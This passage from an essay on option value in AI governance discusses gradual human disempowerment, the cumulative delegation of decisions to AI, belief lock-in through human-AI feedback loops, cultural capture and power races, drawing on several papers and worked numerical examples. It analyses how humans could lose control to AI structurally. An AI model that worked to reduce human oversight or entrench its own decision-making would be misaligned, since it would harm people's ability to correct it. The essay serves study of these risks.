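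Settling space is an exception, because delay could do very little harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that settlers could defend a star system more easily than attackers could take it, so the first division of the stars might last indefinitely. They also calculate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light would need 30 billion years to get to most of the galaxies within reach. A few decades spent deciding who should own what would hardly matter on that scale if everyone waited, but a country that waited alone might get nothing.

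### Losing influence one decision at a time

People could lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people's work. About 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and a government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

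Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that make it hard to stop AI from replacing people. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. People who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer human candidates and more reason to use AI. Companies that profit from the change can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Past regimes that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed because they depended on those people, and AI could end that dependence.

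People might live well on investments or government payments in a fast-growing economy while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment". This outcome would count as a success in a decision market that forecast GDP, as in Buterin's example.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares this future with countries that live on oil revenue and have little need of their citizens' labour. The comparison is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with average incomes in Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is a secure democracy, but it was already one before it found oil. Institutions that exist before the oil revenue arrives seem to matter, which supports the paper's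 advice to pass the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so. Waiting until then would remove a choice, as delay did for the trout.

A premium on irreversible policies would miss most of this process, because each step is reversible by itself. Suppose a government has 20 departments, and any of them can return to human decision-making as long as at least five still employ people who know how to do the work. The first 15 departments can hand their decisions to AI and still return. The sixteenth handover leaves only four departments with such people, so none of the 16 can return, although the proposal looks exactly like the earlier ones. Krutilla worried that unique landscapes would disappear in the same way, through a series of individually reasonable decisions.

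*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also describes loss of control as the sum of many delegations, often individually rational, and says that people may lose the ability to set goals as well as to achieve them. A decision market could in principle price each delegation's effect on later ones, but the effect of a single department would probably be too small to distinguish from noise. A limit on total delegation, such as a minimum number of departments that must keep trained staff, deals with the problem more directly.

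Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, explains how the trained staff might disappear. Agencies that move from crisis to crisis reassign their long-range analysts to emergencies until nobody is left who could challenge an AI system's recommendations. In his simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These dates come from equations, not from observations of any agency, so they don't indicate when this might happen. His proposals, which don't depend on the dates, are to protect the budgets of agencies that work on long-term problems and to reserve some important decisions for people, even though this is less efficient.

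That inefficiency may be worth accepting. In the reform illustration, being able to end a harmful reform after a year adds 5.7 to the value of adopting it, almost half the value of permanent adoption.

Evidence about individuals does not show that a society has reached this point. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people can lose power in their own use of language models, and distinguishes this from a more permanent and structural loss of power. Competition could lead from the first to the second. If people who rely heavily on AI get more done but produce work that does not reflect human values, their work may displace everyone else's.

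### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Language models learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can make false beliefs permanent. In their mathematical model, an AI system and its users all estimate an unknown quantity. They keep receiving new evidence, which should bring their estimates closer to the truth. But the system also learns what each user believes, combines these beliefs and reports the result. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the system. They become more confident, the system learns from their greater confidence, and the cycle repeats.

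Let λ₁ be the weight the AI system gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the system's, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With N − 1 users, the group settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

For 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. If both weights are 0.11, multiplying them together and by the number of users gives 1.21, and everyone's confidence eventually grows by about 10% a round. Each round adds only the same amount of new evidence, so early beliefs outweigh almost everything people learn later. Quasi-option value then disappears, even though people remain free to choose again, because new evidence no longer affects their choices.

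This result depends on the AI system adding up its users' confidence as if they had reached their views independently. If it averaged their views instead, giving each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

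They also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and a trusted adviser. The starting opinions came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and covered four topics, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. Each round, the adviser saw everyone's opinions and announced a combined view, and the simulated people then revised theirs. The group's opinion always ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the adviser and gave them no outside evidence, so the simulation cannot show how stubborn real people would be.

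Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They sorted the concepts in users' messages into a tree of related ideas and measured variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

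The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. This is stronger evidence, because most other influences would not change abruptly on those dates. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

Less variety in what people type into a chatbot falls far short of lock-in. Users may have learned which questions it answers well, and nobody tested whether they kept false beliefs after seeing evidence against them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why variety fell.

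They recommend randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some users. Such trials will become harder to interpret as AI spreads, because even people who never use a chatbot will have friends, teachers and newspapers that do. Releasing a new system in some places before others would preserve a comparison group for longer.

### When the judges change too

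People notice when they lose their jobs or their votes stop counting, but *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that they may not notice when AI changes their culture, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge the change. People who come to prefer AI companions to friends, for example, may say they are content. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, consultations and elections are not enough, and that new kinds of cultural AI should require approval before release.

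This could happen, but the claim is hard to test. If contentment can be a symptom of the problem, no survey can rule the problem out. Nearly every change in values, including the one that turned most people against slavery, also looks like a loss by the standards of the old values. Sahoo treats it as established that recommendation algorithms can radicalise politics and shift elections, but Qiu and colleagues report that reviews of the research on echo chambers have reached no definite conclusion.

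Sahoo proposes an index that would track how much of a society's culture people still create, select and share with one another, and how diverse that culture is. The index could give an early warning without relying on whether people feel content. But citizens' assemblies would set its weights, and their members would belong to the culture they were judging. A high human share also wouldn't guarantee a good culture, since people can write propaganda themselves.

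Decision markets have a similar problem if, as in Hanson's twenty-year measure, part of the score depends on how officials define welfare at the end. Suppose welfare would be 60 without a policy. The policy lowers it to 50 by today's definition, but it also changes people's values, and by the definition they adopt in twenty years their lives score 80. If the later definition has 55% of the weight, the forecast is

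0.45 × 50 + 0.55 × 80 = 66.5.

The policy passes because it changes the people who judge its results. It would fail under a measure that used only today's definition, but so could a policy that helped people see that their old values were wrong.

More research cannot settle which definition is right, because the disagreement is about values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that deciding whether people have lost too much influence involves the same kind of judgement. Officials could still ask traders for a forecast under each definition. If a policy raises welfare under both, the change in values is no reason to reject it. If it raises welfare only under the later one, officials should look at how people's values would change: whether they could hear opposing arguments, meet people who live differently and go back to their old way of life. People with different values may still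 agree that these conditions matter.

### Delay can entrench injustice

In 1792, the House of Commons voted to end the British slave trade "gradually". Parliament did not abolish it until 1807, and in the meantime British ships carried hundreds of thousands more people into slavery. Martin Luther King wrote in 1963, from a jail in Birmingham, Alabama, that for Black Americans "wait" had almost always meant "never". In the reform illustration, his view corresponds to a chance of a free choice later that is far below 0.70. People who benefit from an unjust system can use a delay to strengthen it, and its victims suffer during the delay.

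An average can hide how much the victims lose. If the reform's benefits go to people whose gains deserve three times as much weight, permanent adoption is worth 48 and waiting is worth 51.4, so waiting is better only if the chance of a free later choice exceeds 0.93. With the original figures and a guaranteed choice, it would be worth waiting up to eight years to find out whether the reform is harmful. If opponents had a 10% chance each year of blocking it forever, it would be worth waiting less than three years.

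These are good reasons to count all the losses from delay, which the theory already requires. They do not show that a premium would have protected slavery. People did not need fifteen years of research to know that enslaved people suffered, and abolition was reversible. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. The irreversible harm came from the slave trade, since its victims could not get their lives back. But this defence works only if officials look for permanent harm in the existing system as well as in new proposals.

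### Others may decide first

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which two countries follow the same path of accelerating economic growth, but one starts slightly ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as its rival's at one point, and about 150 times as large one period later. A country that spent this period studying its options might lose them in the meantime.

As in other races to act first, hurrying helps only if the rival's success would do harm. A country gains nothing by rushing to build AI systems it cannot control, even if it finishes first.

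An agreement may be better for both sides, but they need to make it early. Suppose the winner of a race would gain 20, the loser would lose 20, and an agreement to share power would give each side 8. While the odds are even, both expect zero from racing and prefer the agreement. Once one side learns that it will win, it prefers to race. Waiting for more information would therefore prevent the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to accelerate research dramatically. The danger that others will decide first can thus be a reason to negotiate quickly while delaying the irreversible step.

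### Predictions of permanence have often failed

Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lasted twelve years, and few Western experts expected the Soviet Union to collapse when it did. The economist Timur Kuran attributed such surprises to people hiding their opposition while it is dangerous, which can make a regime look secure until shortly before it falls. Predictions about AI may be just as unreliable. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. A war, a chip shortage or a series of failures could make people indispensable again.

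The regimes in this historical record all depended on people who could stop cooperating. If AI replaced those people, the record would be a weaker guide, though nobody knows how much weaker, because AI systems can also fail or be taken over by someone else. Some shifts in power have also outlasted the regimes that caused them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Russia's territory grew fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and that much of the modern state's power still comes from that territory despite the upheavals since.

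A premium can be justified even if the harm eventually ends. If people always manage to end a harmful reform after twenty years, adopting it now is worth 14.3 instead of 12, still less than the 17.1 from waiting. Adopting it now would be better than waiting only if people could end the harm within about three years. Doubts about permanence matter more when people might not be free to choose later. With the twenty-year limit, waiting is better only if the chance of a free choice exceeds 0.83, compared with 0.70 if the harm is permanent.

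### Later generations may use the option badly

Longtermists, who believe that improving the distant future is one of today's most important moral tasks, disagree about how much option value supports their priorities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that people should preserve, and ideally improve, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it, because they are so unsure of what ultimately matters. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz applied a similar idea to human extinction in a 2018 essay. If humanity survives, later generations can still decide whether to settle space, and they will know more about whether that would be good, but extinction would rule out any later decision.

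Other longtermists object that people are least likely to use the option when they need it most. If the future turns out terribly, it will probably be because those in charge are cruel, indifferent or unable to cooperate, and such people are unlikely to put things right. Suppose 80% of possible futures are good and have wise leaders, while the other 20% are bad and leaders would stop the harm in only a tenth of them. Leaders would then choose well in 82% of all futures, but the option would prevent harm in only 10% of the bad ones.

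The objection is correct, and it applies to more than extinction. In the reform example, waiting is no better than adopting the reform permanently if later officials have only a 10% chance of dropping a harmful reform and would otherwise make it permanent. We therefore cannot conclude from option value alone that humanity's survival will be good, because that depends on who will hold power and what they will want.

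A related dispute is whether people can leave hard problems to future AI. Some who expect superintelligent AI think it can solve everything else if its goals match human interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some decisions will come before such systems exist, and that some solutions will no longer be available by then.

If later generations may choose badly, the present one could try to bind them. In a 2022 book, MacAskill described the paradox that preventing values from being locked in may require locking in some institutions. Every generation can claim that its successors will be worse, and if Europeans had acted on that belief in 1700, they might have bound their descendants to a world with slavery. Binding later generations is safest when the rules protect their ability to choose again, as regular elections and independent courts do, without dictating what they choose.

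Dividing power is another safeguard. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's resilience to its many parts, which have not all failed for the same reasons. Suppose five institutions can each veto a harmful reform, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the harm. The chance that at least one stops the reform is 83% if they judge independently, but only 30% if all five rely on the same AI model and make the same mistakes.

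Vetoes can also block good reforms. If each of the five independent institutions had a 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a beneficial reform, at least one would do so 23% of the time. Waiting a year would then be worth about 12.3, no more than with only one such institution. Several independent vetoes are much more useful if a mistaken veto delays a good reform for a year instead of ending it.
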